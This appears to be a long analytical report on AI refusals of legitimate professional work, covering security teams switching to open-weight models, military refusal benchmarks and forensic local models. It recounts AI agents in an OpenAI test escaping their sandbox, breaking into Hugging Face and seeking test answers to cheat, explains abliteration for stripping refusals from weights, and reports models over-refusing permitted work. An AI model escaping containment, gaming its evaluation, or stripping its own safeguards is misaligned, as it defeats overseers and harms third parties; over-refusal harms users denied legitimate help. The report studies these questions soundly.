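It seems odd that a true statement about one's job should make a model more suspicious. But the model usually cannot check the statement, and attackers can pose as defenders. What the claim reveals depends on who tends to make it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact:

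posterior odds of malice = prior odds × P(claim | malicious) / P(claim | legitimate)

The prior odds are the ratio of malicious to legitimate users before anyone has mentioned a profession. P(claim | malicious) is the share of malicious users who claim a profession, and P(claim | legitimate) is the share of legitimate users who do. If malicious users make the claim more often, P(claim | malicious) / P(claim | legitimate) is greater than one, and the claim raises the odds that a user is malicious.

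Suppose 2 per cent of the people sending a certain kind of request are malicious. Of these, 90 per cent claim a profession because they expect to need an excuse, compared with 60 per cent of legitimate users. The prior odds that a user is malicious are 2 to 98, or about 0.020. Multiplying by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, gives odds of about 0.031, a probability of roughly 3 per cent. A user who claims a profession is therefore slightly more likely to be malicious than the average user, even though most people who make the claim are telling the truth.

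Counting people gives the same result. Among 10,000 users, 180 of the 200 malicious ones claim a profession, and so do 5,880 of the 9,800 legitimate ones. A model that refused everyone who made the claim would turn away about 33 legitimate users for every malicious one. In this example, only 20 of the 3,940 users who claim no profession are malicious, or about 0.5 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent of those who claim one.

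A rise from 2 to 3 per cent would change the outcome only for requests that were already close to being refused. Kucherenko and colleagues suggest that harmless prompts about criminal law are often this close, and that the claim of authority is enough to get them refused. This would also explain why the claim has little effect on a model such as Qwen 3, which is far from refusing most of these prompts.

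Models do not necessarily calculate anything like this, and they may learn the wrong ratio. Campbell and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for their result. The statement of authorisation may mark the subject as sensitive, or the model may have learned to associate such statements with jailbreak attempts, which often include false ones. If the second explanation is right, and false claims are more common in training examples than among real users, the effect would be larger than it should be. For instance, if 90 per cent of the malicious examples and only 10 per cent of the legitimate ones included a claim, the ratio would be 9 instead of 1.5. A model that applied it to real users would raise the probability of malice from 2 per cent to about 16 per cent.

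The legal study gives some reason to doubt that models refuse simply because a stated role resembles a jailbreak. Gemma and Apertus refused more often when the prompt politely stated a legal role than when it openly told them to ignore their restrictions. If the role caused refusals only because it resembled a jailbreak, the open attempt should have caused at least as many. But the open attempt may have caused some refusals and prevented others, which would hide the effect. Kucherenko and colleagues do not determine the cause.

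One response is to give stated purposes less weight. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) describe two requests that each asked a model to search a company's cloud storage for passwords and then clear the access logs. Three leading models refused one and carried out the other because the opening words differed. Linder and colleagues propose judging requests by their technical content instead, including how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm could follow, and how often legitimate users need the same thing.

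A model that followed this approach would no longer penalise an honest lawyer or analyst for giving a job title, or reward people for a good story. But it would not help a professional whose legitimate task looks unusual. The experts who worked on the framework judged that legitimate users would rarely ask for the passwords and cleared logs, and saw limited defensive benefit without further context. They did accept that similar actions may arise in rare audits or incident responses.

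Context that a developer can check would help such a user much more than a sentence in the prompt. Suppose 30 per cent of legitimate users can pass an identity and employment check, but only 1 per cent of malicious users can. The ratio in Bayes' rule becomes 1/30, and passing the check lowers the probability of malice from 2 per cent to about 0.07 per cent. The professional may be giving the same information in both cases, but the check makes it useful evidence because a false version is harder to produce.

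## Why did security teams move to open-weight models in 2026?

In the two best documented cases, a team at Hugging Face and a team working with the AI researcher Andrew Ng began security work on leading American models, then switched to Chinese open-weight models after the American ones refused. Refusals explain why these teams switched when they did, but teams may have other good reasons to stay with open-weight models, including lower prices, privacy and protection against losing access. Several of the people who have described switching also promote open models.

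### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, agents have to find and exploit software flaws. The agents escaped the closed environment meant to keep them off the internet, and Hugging Face believes they then searched its servers for the test's solutions to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents coordinating the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

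The agents got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in how Hugging Face processed uploads. They then collected passwords and access keys and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. A monitoring system that uses language models to sort security alerts flagged the break-in, and the company's responders had to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 actions. Most of those actions had failed, so the few that mattered were hard to find. Hugging Face observed that AI attackers increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

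Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, says the responders first submitted large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code to leading hosted models for analysis, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The company wrote that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

The first disclosure did not name the models. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) explains that Hugging Face named them eleven days later in a longer technical report. They were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work". That wording suggests they did some of it. The first disclosure also referred to "providers" in the plural, so another company's model may have refused as well. Because Opus refused too, switching from Fable to an older Claude model,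 as Anthropic's automatic fallback does, would probably not have solved the problem.

The team then used its own machines to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, had released in mid-June. Hugging Face's disclosure mentions no changes to the model, so the team seems not to have needed an uncensored version.

### What the analysis recovered

Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze the whole log. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed traces that would reveal the intruder elsewhere, identified the passwords and keys it had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. The second report, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), describes the investigation with GLM-5.2 in more detail.

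The intruder had encrypted much of its code and split it into pieces. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a summary in which the company credits open-weight models, especially GLM-5.2, with deciphering most of it. Investigators grouped about 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters and compared them with Hugging Face's records. They concluded that the intruder had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test, and had read some search query records.

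The substitution succeeded, but it is harder to judge how well GLM-5.2 did the work. Hugging Face is the main source on the quality of the analysis, and it did not publish a comparison with what Claude would have produced. It also brought in outside forensic specialists, and OpenAI contributed to the second report.

The analysis did not identify who was behind the attack. The log recorded what the agents did, which would not necessarily show who was running them. On 16 July Hugging Face still did not know which model had powered the agents, and it found out only after OpenAI discovered signs of the escape in its own systems.

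OpenAI announced its models' involvement on 21 July. In the same post, which AsiaOne quoted, it said it had added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme to help improve the company's defences. That was eight days after the last recorded action of the attack, too late for the first round of analysis. The access also did not address the refusals Hugging Face had described in most detail, which came from Anthropic's models.

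### Did the switch slow the response?

Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, wrote that moving to GLM-5.2 "delayed their response". Hugging Face wrote that its AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Both statements can be true, because Talos seems to be comparing the switch with using a hosted model that cooperated at once, while Hugging Face was comparing AI analysis with analysis by hand.

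Suppose an analysis would take 5 hours with a hosted model that didn't refuse and 72 hours by hand. The team loses 2 hours to refusals, spends 3 hours setting up its own model, and completes the analysis in another 6. It finishes after 11 hours, 6 hours later than if the hosted model hadn't refused and 61 hours sooner than by hand.

Neither organisation published figures for the delay, but the dates limit how long it could have been. On Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week" and had already analysed the full log. The failed attempts, the switch and the analysis must all have fitted into those few days. Talos gave no source or duration for the delay it described. The refusals almost certainly caused some delay, but Hugging Face's account of its own analysis, which describes fast work, is better evidence than Talos's claim.

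The delay in the analysis may not have delayed stopping the attack. Hugging Face was already working to shut down the intrusion when it recovered the agents' logs from an outside machine. Late analysis can still do harm, because until responders know which keys an intruder has taken, they must either replace every key or risk leaving a stolen one active.

Hugging Face was also unusually well placed to switch because, as Talos pointed out, its business includes hosting open-weight models. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) puts the model's size at about 753 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would take up about 753 gigabytes of memory, far more than an office computer has. Talos warned that buying suitable processors can take months, so for a company that had none, the delay could easily last longer than the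 incident.

### Andrew Ng's code review and other cases

Ng's team was checking the code of OpenWorker, its own open-source agent for office tasks such as sending messages and updating calendars, not responding to an attack. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, Ng (2026) reports that both Anthropic's Claude Code with Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol refused the team's request. Codex mapped out possible lines of attack and then would not go further. Claude Code apparently tried to continue on a less capable model.

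The team switched to Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and GLM-5.2. Ng writes that the two models completed the review and gave the team more confidence in its code, but he does not report how many flaws they found or whether the team tried the less capable Claude model. If that model could have done the review, the team still had help available after the refusal, though with some loss of quality or convenience.

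The team also changed the harness, the program that gives a model its instructions and lets it read files and run commands. The team had used Claude Code and Codex with the American models, but used OpenWorker with the Chinese ones. A model's instructions can affect whether it refuses, so the new harness may also have reduced refusals.

Ng could see no security benefit in refusing to help developers find flaws in their own code. That is true for the developers, but an attacker looking for a way into OpenWorker could have sent the same files with the same request, because anyone can download an open-source project's code. Hugging Face's request was easier to distinguish from an attack, at least in principle, because it concerned the record of an intrusion that had already happened.

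David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, publicised a developer's report that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs for $250 after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused. SiliconANGLE cautioned that this was one user's claim and that costs are hard to compare without knowing exactly what work was done. The report also gives too little detail for anyone to check the result.

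Press reports from the same month suggest the problem was wider. TechCrunch reported that limits meant to stop malicious hackers were hindering legitimate defenders and offensive security researchers, who look for weaknesses by attacking systems. OODA Loop reproduced the opening of that report in *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*. Antipov wrote in July that models could refuse to analyse how a flaw might be exploited even when the product's owner had given permission. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) described researchers leaving American models for open ones, some of them Chinese.

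These reports are better evidence that researchers were frustrated than that switching solved their problem, because they do not measure how often the replacement model finished the job. The three articles may also describe some of the same researchers, since news outlets often draw on one another's interviews. Developers have more reason to be cautious about offensive work than about log analysis, because offensive work may produce a working attack.

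### How an emergency switch becomes a standing policy

Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model "vetted and ready before an incident". Four days after the disclosure, its website carried a practical guide to doing this, *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026). A team that follows this advice has chosen a fallback model before any model refuses its work.

Talos recommended starting with an audit of how often models refuse the team's requests. Such an audit is more useful if it measures each type of task separately, preferably with material from past incidents, because an overall rate can mislead. Suppose a team sends 10,000 requests a month and models refuse 300, or 3 per cent. Those refusals include 250 of the 500 requests that involve malware and 50 of the other 9,500. During an incident, half of the team's requests might involve malware, and at the same rates the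 models would refuse about 25 per cent of all its requests.

Talos then set out four ways to avoid depending on a hosted model's refusals.

| Arrangement | How it works | Drawback, according to Talos |
|---|---|---|
| Private infrastructure | The team runs a model on its own processors or a dedicated private cloud | High initial cost, scarce hardware and expertise |
| Model as a service | The team chooses the model and another company runs it without adding filters | Dedicated capacity is often scarce, and shared capacity may bring the filters back |
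| Hybrid fallback | A hosted model does most work, and refused requests go to a model the team controls | The two models may treat the same request differently |
| Collective inference | Organisations in one industry pay for a shared model | Members must agree on rules, and may all need it at once |

The hybrid fallback is closest to what Hugging Face did under pressure, except that a program makes the switch. A gateway sends every request to the hosted model and checks the reply. If the hosted model refuses, the gateway sends the same request to the team's own model, and the analyst may see only the final answer.

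A gateway can detect a refusal by Anthropic's classifiers from the code that marks it, but it has to recognise the model's own refusals from their wording, which is harder. If it relied on a list of phrases, as the competition study did, it could mistake a good malware analysis for a refusal and replace it with an answer from a possibly weaker model.

The hybrid arrangement also gives up part of what Hugging Face gained, because by the time the hosted model refuses, the request has already left the company, along with any passwords or client data in it. A team that wants to avoid this would send its most sensitive work straight to its own model. That would also reduce the risk to its account, since a gateway that automatically submits every piece of malware to a hosted model could get the account flagged. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, listed "getting your account flagged"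 among the dangers of relying on hosted models during an attack (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*).

An automatic fallback would probably raise the substitution rate. At Hugging Face, someone had to notice the refusals, choose another model and set it up, and a busy team might give up at any of these steps. A gateway configured in advance handles them automatically. It also hides the switch from the developer of the model that refused, whose records show only the refusal and no further requests for that task.

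Once a team runs an open-weight model as a fallback for refused requests, it has a financial reason to use it for other work. If a suitable server costs $20 an hour, or $14,400 for a 30-day month, handling only 100 refused requests costs $144 each, while adding 99,900 routine tasks lowers the average to about 14 cents. The team may therefore move many tasks that the hosted model would have accepted, and some of them may not return even if the developer later reduces its false refusals.

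Talos's advice does not show how many security teams have adopted these arrangements. A count would have to separate fallbacks that teams use from those they have only installed, since a model kept for emergencies may go unused for months.

### Would the teams have switched anyway?

Open-weight models had other attractions in 2026. SiliconANGLE reported that GLM-5.2 was far cheaper to run than Anthropic's models, and AsiaOne described Chinese open models as nearly as good as the leading American ones at lower cost. Running a model in-house also keeps data private. Hugging Face called this a "second benefit" of its switch, because neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left its systems.

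Self-hosting can also be faster, but only for a team that already has a model running, which doesn't have to apply for trusted access. Delangue told Forlini that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission".

Another reason was the fear of losing access altogether. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports of a jailbreak. Dozens of security leaders warned that this could weaken American cyber defences, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Fable was available again by the time Hugging Face needed it in July, but a team that had suddenly lost a model would have good reason to keep one that nobody could withdraw. Talos raised the milder concern that a developer can change a model's policy or behaviour without warning and disrupt work that depends on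 it.

Hosted models also require access keys, secret codes that let software use a paid account and that thieves can steal. In October 2026 a breach at OpenCode, a coding tool that works with models from several companies, may have exposed the keys of 1.4 per cent of the users of its Console service, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026). Poireault (2026), in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*, reported that the risk extended to users of all three companies' models. A team that cancels an exposed key also cuts off its own tools until it installs a new one. A self-hosted model needs no key from an outside provider, but it is only as secure as the machines it runs on, and attackers had just broken into Hugging Face's own machines.

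Hugging Face already had the hardware and expertise to run open-weight models when the attack began, and GLM-5.2 was just as cheap and private before the refusals as after them. The responders still tried hosted models first. Price and privacy were evidently not enough to make them start with GLM-5.2, so the refusals probably prompted the switch. The same reasoning applies to Ng's team, which had its own harness for open models but began with Claude Code and Codex.

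It is harder to tell whether refusals caused the researchers in the press reports to switch. Begeek mentions that open models attract researchers because they are flexible, run locally and refuse less. Someone who switched for all three reasons might have done so even without refusals, and the reports do not show which model each researcher tried first.

Usage figures are weaker still as evidence about refusals. AsiaOne reported that GLM-5.2, launched in June, had climbed quickly on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Most of those developers may never have had a request refused. The growth also does not show a move towards self-hosting, because developers who use the model through OpenRouter are not running it on their own machines.

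Several of the witnesses benefit when people use open models. Hugging Face's business is built around them, and Delangue had already opposed American restrictions on them. Ng was promoting OpenWorker and urging readers to keep defending open models in Washington. Cisco sells data-centre equipment that companies can use to run AI themselves. All of them have reason to publicise cases where a refusal led someone to switch models, but little reason to publicise cases where rewording the request was enough.

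Their accounts could still be true. Anthropic's help page warned that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis, which makes Hugging Face's experience easy to believe. An Anthropic study also gives some support, although the company has the opposite interest. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) criticised the weak safeguards on GLM-5.2's successor but accepted that its abilities can also help defenders. The witnesses' interests matter more for judging how common such cases are.

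A better test would follow teams that use both open-weight and hosted models while a developer reduces its hosted model's false refusals and prices stay the same. If the teams moved work back to the hosted model, refusals had been the reason they weren't using it for that work. Otherwise, cost, privacy or habit would more likely explain their choice. Hugging Face's admission to OpenAI's programme created a small version of this test, since the company can now choose between GLM-5.2 and a less restricted OpenAI model for its next investigation.

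### Hugging Face's view of safeguards

Hugging Face advised defenders to prepare a model of their own, but it did not conclude that developers should remove their safeguards. "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models," the company wrote, adding that it was sharing its experience with the providers concerned.

Others drew broader conclusions from the same case. Delangue wrote on X that all defenders need "more powerful models without restrictions". Sacks argued there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones would perform. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, told Reuters that the refusals were creating an opening for competitors, but that the answer was "not simply to remove" the safeguards.

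The company's narrower conclusion fits the evidence best. The case shows that refusals slowed one group of defenders and led them to move their work to another model, but not how many attackers the same safeguards blocked.

The attacker's identity further limits what the case shows. The intruder was a group of agents in an internal OpenAI test, which Talos described as running with the safeguards deliberately removed. No outside criminal had got past a public model's refusals or downloaded an open-weight model to avoid them. Hugging Face did not yet know who was responsible when it observed, correctly, that the intruder "was bound by no usage policy" while its own responders were.

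## Do other professions switch, or build models of their own?

The US military has obtained models adapted to refuse less, but it also continues to buy general models from large AI companies. Specialists in digital forensics, who recover and analyse evidence from phones and computers, have built their own models too, but mainly to keep evidence confidential and get better answers. There is good evidence of what organisations in both fields built or bought, but very little about what individual officers or investigators do after a refusal.

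### How often do models refuse military questions?

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones on questions that soldiers might legitimately ask. All 20 authors work for EdgeRunner AI, an American company that develops military models and benefits if commercial ones look unsuitable.

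The researchers used three sets of questions. US Army veterans wrote 221 questions without AI help, choosing ones they considered realistic, common and likely to trigger a refusal. An OpenAI model wrote another 1,047, many of them unrealistic or impossible to answer. For the third set, three other models wrote variations on the veterans' questions, and the researchers kept the 1,500 that the models rated highest.

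The table shows how some of the public models handled the veterans' questions, in per cent. The remaining replies were evasive or blank, or said that the model lacked the information.

| Model | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 25.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 33.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4 | 54.6 |
| Grok 4 | 42.1 | 45.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2 | 45.1 |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2 | 95.2 |
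| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 1.8 | 98.2 |

These differences suggest that a soldier whose question is refused could gain a lot by switching models. DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, must have answered at least 65 per cent of the questions GPT 5.2 left unanswered, given how many more it answered overall. The test does not show how often soldiers would switch, because none were choosing a model, and it did not check whether the answers were correct. Changing a setting can matter as much as switching to another company's model, as Grok 4.1 Fast refused 41.6 per cent of the questions with its reasoning mode off and 83.3 per cent with it on.

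The method for counting refusals was better than the keyword search used in the student cyber defence study. A program looked for phrases such as "I can't", and an AI judge then decided whether each reply containing one was really a refusal. Two other judge models agreed with it at least 98.6 per cent of the time, although all three could make the same mistakes. A vague reply with none of the listed phrases counted as an answer, so the study may understate how often models avoided a question.

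The highest refusal rate in the study, about 98 percent, came from one small Amazon model, on questions chosen because models were likely to refuse them. Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026) nevertheless reported that the best-known models reject military commands "some 98 percent of the time". The models in the study are also several releases behind those available in late 2026.

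### Why did another military test find so few refusals?

In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American military rules on the law of war, the use of force and professional ethics. No model refused more than 1.7 per cent of the questions, and across all the models only 33 of about 10,900 replies were refusals. One question asks when a unit may attack a target if it expects 15 civilian deaths, and the correct answer states the legal test of proportionality.

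A low refusal rate on one test does not predict a low rate on the other. GPT-5 Mini refused 94.7 per cent of the veterans' questions and none of those in ARMOR 2025. DeepSeek R1 refused less than any other public model in FitzGerald's study, but had the second-highest refusal rate in ARMOR 2025, at 1.3 per cent.

The gap exists mainly because the researchers chose their questions differently. The veterans looked for questions that models would probably refuse, while Johns and colleagues reviewed theirs by hand to keep out violence, so that safety filters reacting to single words would not distort the results. The multiple-choice format also made refusals less likely, because picking an answer gives an attacker much less than a written plan would.

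Neither test shows how often models refuse military work overall, which depends on the mix of requests. If 5 per cent of a staff officer's requests resembled the veterans' questions and the rest resembled those in ARMOR 2025, GPT-5 Mini would refuse about 4.7 per cent of them, based on its refusal rates in the two tests. If 40 per cent of a targeting specialist's requests resembled the veterans' questions, it would refuse about 38 per cent. The veterans judged their questions common, but nobody has published logs that would show how common they are.

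On questions about military rules, wrong answers were a much bigger problem than refusals. The models' average accuracy in ARMOR 2025 ranged from 81.1 to 95.4 per cent. Johns and colleagues still consider the refusals important because they tended to concern serious decisions, such as when troops may open fire or how they should treat detainees. But the refusal counts are small and include any reply that did not match one of the options, so a few may have been formatting errors.

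### What does it cost to remove refusals?

Training a model on military material does not necessarily make it refuse less. EdgeRunner built its 20B model by further training OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b for military use. The original refused 97 per cent of the veterans' questions, and EdgeRunner's version refused 96.7 per cent.

FitzGerald and colleagues therefore abliterated the model. To find the pattern that marks refusal, they used harmful and harmless requests, none of them military:

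r = average activity on harmful requests − average activity on harmless requests

The result, r, is a direction in the model's internal activity. They then changed the parameters to suppress activity along it:

W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

Here W is a block of parameters, W′ is the altered block, and r̂ is r scaled to a length of one. If r̂ is (1, 0) and the original block would output (3, 4), the altered block outputs (0, 4), which removes the part along r̂ and keeps the rest. A program called Heretic tried 10,000 combinations of settings for how strongly to make this change in each layer of the model.

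In the version the researchers highlight, the answer rate on the veterans' questions rose from 3 to 69.5 per cent, and refusals fell to 29 per cent. The model's scores on other military tasks, such as combat medicine and logistics, fell by an average of 2 per cent in relative terms, so a model that had answered 80 of 100 questions correctly would now answer about 78. The model still refused 57 per cent of the harmful requests that Heretic used to measure its progress, so it had kept many of its general refusals.

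Removing more of the refusals reduced the model's performance much more. Each row below is a different version of the same model, and the last two columns show the average change from the unaltered version.

| Veterans' questions answered | Military task scores | General task scores |
|---|---|---|
| 50.2% | −1.1% | −1.5% |
| 69.5% | −2.0% | −2.3% |
| 88.2% | −7.1% | −3.8% |
| 93.1% | −14.3% | −5.6% |
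| 82.7% | −34.2% | −10.3% |

The last row shows the most heavily altered version. It had the lowest average scores on both kinds of task and even answered fewer of the veterans' questions than the version in the row above.

Whether stronger abliteration is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Suppose the unaltered model is right 80 per cent of the time when it answers, and that abliteration reduces accuracy on the veterans' questions as much as it does on other military tasks. Out of 100 such questions, the version with a 69.5 per cent answer rate would get about 54 right and 15 wrong. The version with a 93.1 per cent answer rate would get about 64 right and 29 wrong. The extra abliteration would therefore add nine or ten right answers and 14 wrong ones. After a refusal, a soldier at least knows to look elsewhere, while a wrong answer may not be noticeable until someone acts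 on it.

Averages also hide large differences between tasks. One version of the model answered 79.6 per cent of the veterans' questions. Its scores on one combat medicine test hardly changed, while its scores on questions about the C-130 transport aircraft fell by 16.2 per cent. FitzGerald and colleagues read some of the new mistakes and found no clear pattern. The model reasoned at the same length as before but was wrong more often.

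The loss in performance also varies between models. A publicly available abliterated version of Google's Gemma 3 12B answered 95.5 per cent of the veterans' questions, up from 41.8 per cent, but its scores fell by 12.3 per cent on general tasks and by 27.8 per cent on a set of very difficult science questions. An organisation that downloads an uncensored model should test it on its own work instead of assuming a loss of about 2 per cent.

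### Should a military model learn to refuse in the first place?

FitzGerald and colleagues describe abliteration as a stopgap. They argue that developers can eliminate refusals and keep full accuracy only if all of a model's later training, in which it learns how to respond to users, leaves out examples that teach it to refuse military questions. They would keep other safety behaviour, such as protecting personal information, and remove only what stops soldiers from doing their jobs.

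The argument is plausible, since a model that never learned to refuse these questions would not need damaging changes later. But the study does not measure how accurate a purpose-trained model would be or what it would cost, because all three military models were adapted from existing ones. EdgeRunner could also benefit from the argument, since it would be an obvious company to hire for the work.

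The study's results suggest it would be easier to start from a model that refuses less. EdgeRunner Medium, which the company fine-tuned from a model by the French developer Mistral, answered 63.7 per cent of the veterans' questions. DeepSeek R1 answered 66.7 per cent without any military training, although an American force may not want to rely on a Chinese model. Both came close to the abliterated model's 69.5 per cent. EdgeRunner deserves credit for publishing these figures, which weaken the case for its preferred solution.

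### What has the military done about refusals?

The clearest case of building a model because of refusals is Defense Llama, which Scale AI adapted from Meta's Llama 3. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024) reports that officials approved to use AI on classified networks found that models still would not fully answer some questions about war planning. Dan Tadross, who ran the company's federal work, said an officer who is told to "seek a diplomatic solution" during an exercise will slam the laptop closed. "We needed to figure out a way to get around those refusals," he said.

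Scale AI trained the model on military doctrine, humanitarian law and Pentagon policy, and gave it the formal tone of intelligence reports. Some military commands were using it by November 2024. Hugging Face switched to an existing model within days, while Scale AI spent about a year adapting one.

In a demonstration for DefenseScoop, Scale AI's Defense Llama described the tactics Iran had used against coalition forces, and another company's model refused to. Scale AI chose the questions, so the demonstration does not show how often this happens. Its *Defense Llama* (2024) gives the example of a planner who needs to know how an adversary would attack an American base, which someone planning the attack could also ask.

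A model that doesn't refuse may still answer badly. Scale AI advertised the model with a question about which bomb to use on a building while limiting harm to civilians. Specialists told The Intercept (2024) that the question left out essential facts, such as what the building was and where it stood. One of them criticised the suggested use of a 2,000-pound bomb, a type that had killed many civilians in Gaza. A refusal from a general model would have been frustrating, but a confident answer to such a badly posed question could be worse.

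Military customers can also avoid switching by asking a general supplier for a version that refuses less. Anthropic says its Claude Gov models, which it built using feedback from government customers, "refuse less when engaging with classified information". It also says they understand intelligence documents better, so refusals were only one reason for the product.

The Pentagon seems to have wanted something similar from OpenAI. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document calling for "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected that wording in a draft, and the Pentagon says the phrase appears in no active contract with the company. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the statement. The corresponding text in the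 version signed on 27 February is blacked out. The document is good evidence that the Pentagon asked for such models, but not that OpenAI agreed to supply them.

It is also unclear what "minimal" would have meant. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that the phrase probably referred to a model with few or no safeguards. FitzGerald and colleagues want a model that answers military questions but keeps its other safety behaviour. Either model could meet a contract that specified only a low refusal rate.

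The Trump administration's 2026 dispute with Anthropic was about contract terms rather than a model's refusals, and it could have happened even if the model had not been trained to refuse anything. According to The Intercept, Anthropic said its deal for classified networks collapsed because the Pentagon would not accept bans on using its technology for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The administration then moved to bar the company from government work, although a judge later overturned the company's designation as a supply-chain risk.

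The Pentagon is still adopting general models. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) reports that on 1 May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put advanced AI on its classified networks. One stated aim was to avoid depending on a single supplier. If one model refused a request, an officer could try another on the same network without new hardware or approval for a new supplier.

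Companies that sell specialised military models also give reasons other than refusals. Tyler Saltsman, EdgeRunner's chief executive and a co-author of the refusal study, told Fox Business in *Former Army officer develops offline AI for military use* that general models lack military expertise. Defense One reports that EdgeRunner's models can run without an internet connection, which is useful on a submarine or in the field. It also reports that the company is working with the Navy and Special Operations Command. Those customers might want an offline model even if commercial models never refused.

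Other suppliers are more concerned about what the models cannot do. In Washington Technology's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (2026), one developer says that models like Claude cannot work out which weapons need to be where, and when, across a large operation. Secrecy can be a reason to protect a commercial model with extra software instead of replacing it. Fortune (2026) describes companies that build such software so that organisations can use the models without exposing secret documents. All these problems would remain if the models stopped refusing.

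### Why do forensic investigators use local models?

Wickramasekara, Breitinger and Scanlon (2024) make a similar argument about refusals in digital forensics in *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models for Improving Digital Forensic Investigation*. An investigator looking for evidence about drugs or other illegal material may run into a model's restrictions on those subjects, which they say "further supports the argument" for a model made for the field. They don't measure how often this happens. Their main objection to public models is that the evidence is too sensitive to send to an outside company, which they think makes these models generally unsuitable for casework.

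The models researchers have built since then fit the concern about sensitive evidence better than the one about refusals. For *ForensicLLM*, Sharma, Ghawaly and colleagues (2025) adapted a small Llama model to run on a single high-end consumer graphics card. They wanted to protect case data, work without an internet connection, and reduce invented answers. They had OpenAI's hosted GPT-4 Turbo write the training material, about 10,000 questions and answers drawn from 1,082 published research papers. They were evidently willing to use a hosted model when the documents were public, which supports confidentiality as the reason for keeping casework local.

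Specialised training improved the answers only slightly more than letting the original Llama model look up passages from the research papers. An AI judge gave ForensicLLM an average score of 2.75 out of 5, compared with 2.63 for Llama with those passages and 2.38 for Llama without them. ForensicLLM named a correct author or title for its sources in 86.6 per cent of its 2,244 answers. In the other 300, neither matched the material it had been given, which is a serious weakness in work that may end up in court.

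Thirty-two people, most of them with experience in digital forensics, also tried the models on an invented bank robbery and a missing person case. They rated ForensicLLM highest for correctness and relevance, but found the model with the look-up system slightly more useful. One participant asked which tools could bypass the PIN on a seized phone, which a thief might also ask. The participants' ratings do not distinguish a refusal from a poor answer, so the study cannot show whether ForensicLLM refuses such questions less often than the original model.

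The Netherlands Forensic Institute is developing an assistant for Hansken, its system for searching digital evidence. Its researchers experimented with ChatGPT in 2023, and by April 2025 their prototype was running a small open-weight DeepSeek model on a local computer (Henseler, 2025, *Deep Reasoning and Large Context Windows*). This move from a hosted model to a local one is not evidence of switching after a refusal. The institute planned to put the model on a server within Hansken, which would keep evidence in the system investigators already use.

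Users of Cyber Triage, a tool for investigating computer break-ins, have also asked how to connect it to local models only. Its makers wrote *DFIR + AI* after these requests, and they describe the benefit as not having to send case data elsewhere.

A recent choice of model suggests that refusals matter less to forensic researchers than to military ones. In *Hey GPT-OSS, looks like you got it*, Michelet, Schneider and colleagues (2026) chose gpt-oss-20b, the same model that refused 97 per cent of the veterans' military questions. They wanted to keep data away from outside companies and to read the model's reasoning, since an investigator may have to justify a conclusion in court. Their tasks included checking a suspect's messages and deciding whether a laptop had been used to attack a server. The reasoning helped people understand and check the answers, but often only to a limited extent.

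Running a model locally solves the confidentiality problem, but the model may still refuse requests, as did some of the small models that Kucherenko and colleagues tested for legal work. A forensic laboratory that chooses a local model for privacy could also face refusals in drug or violence cases, and would have to test for them separately.

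## What do professionals gain and lose with an open-weight or uncensored model?

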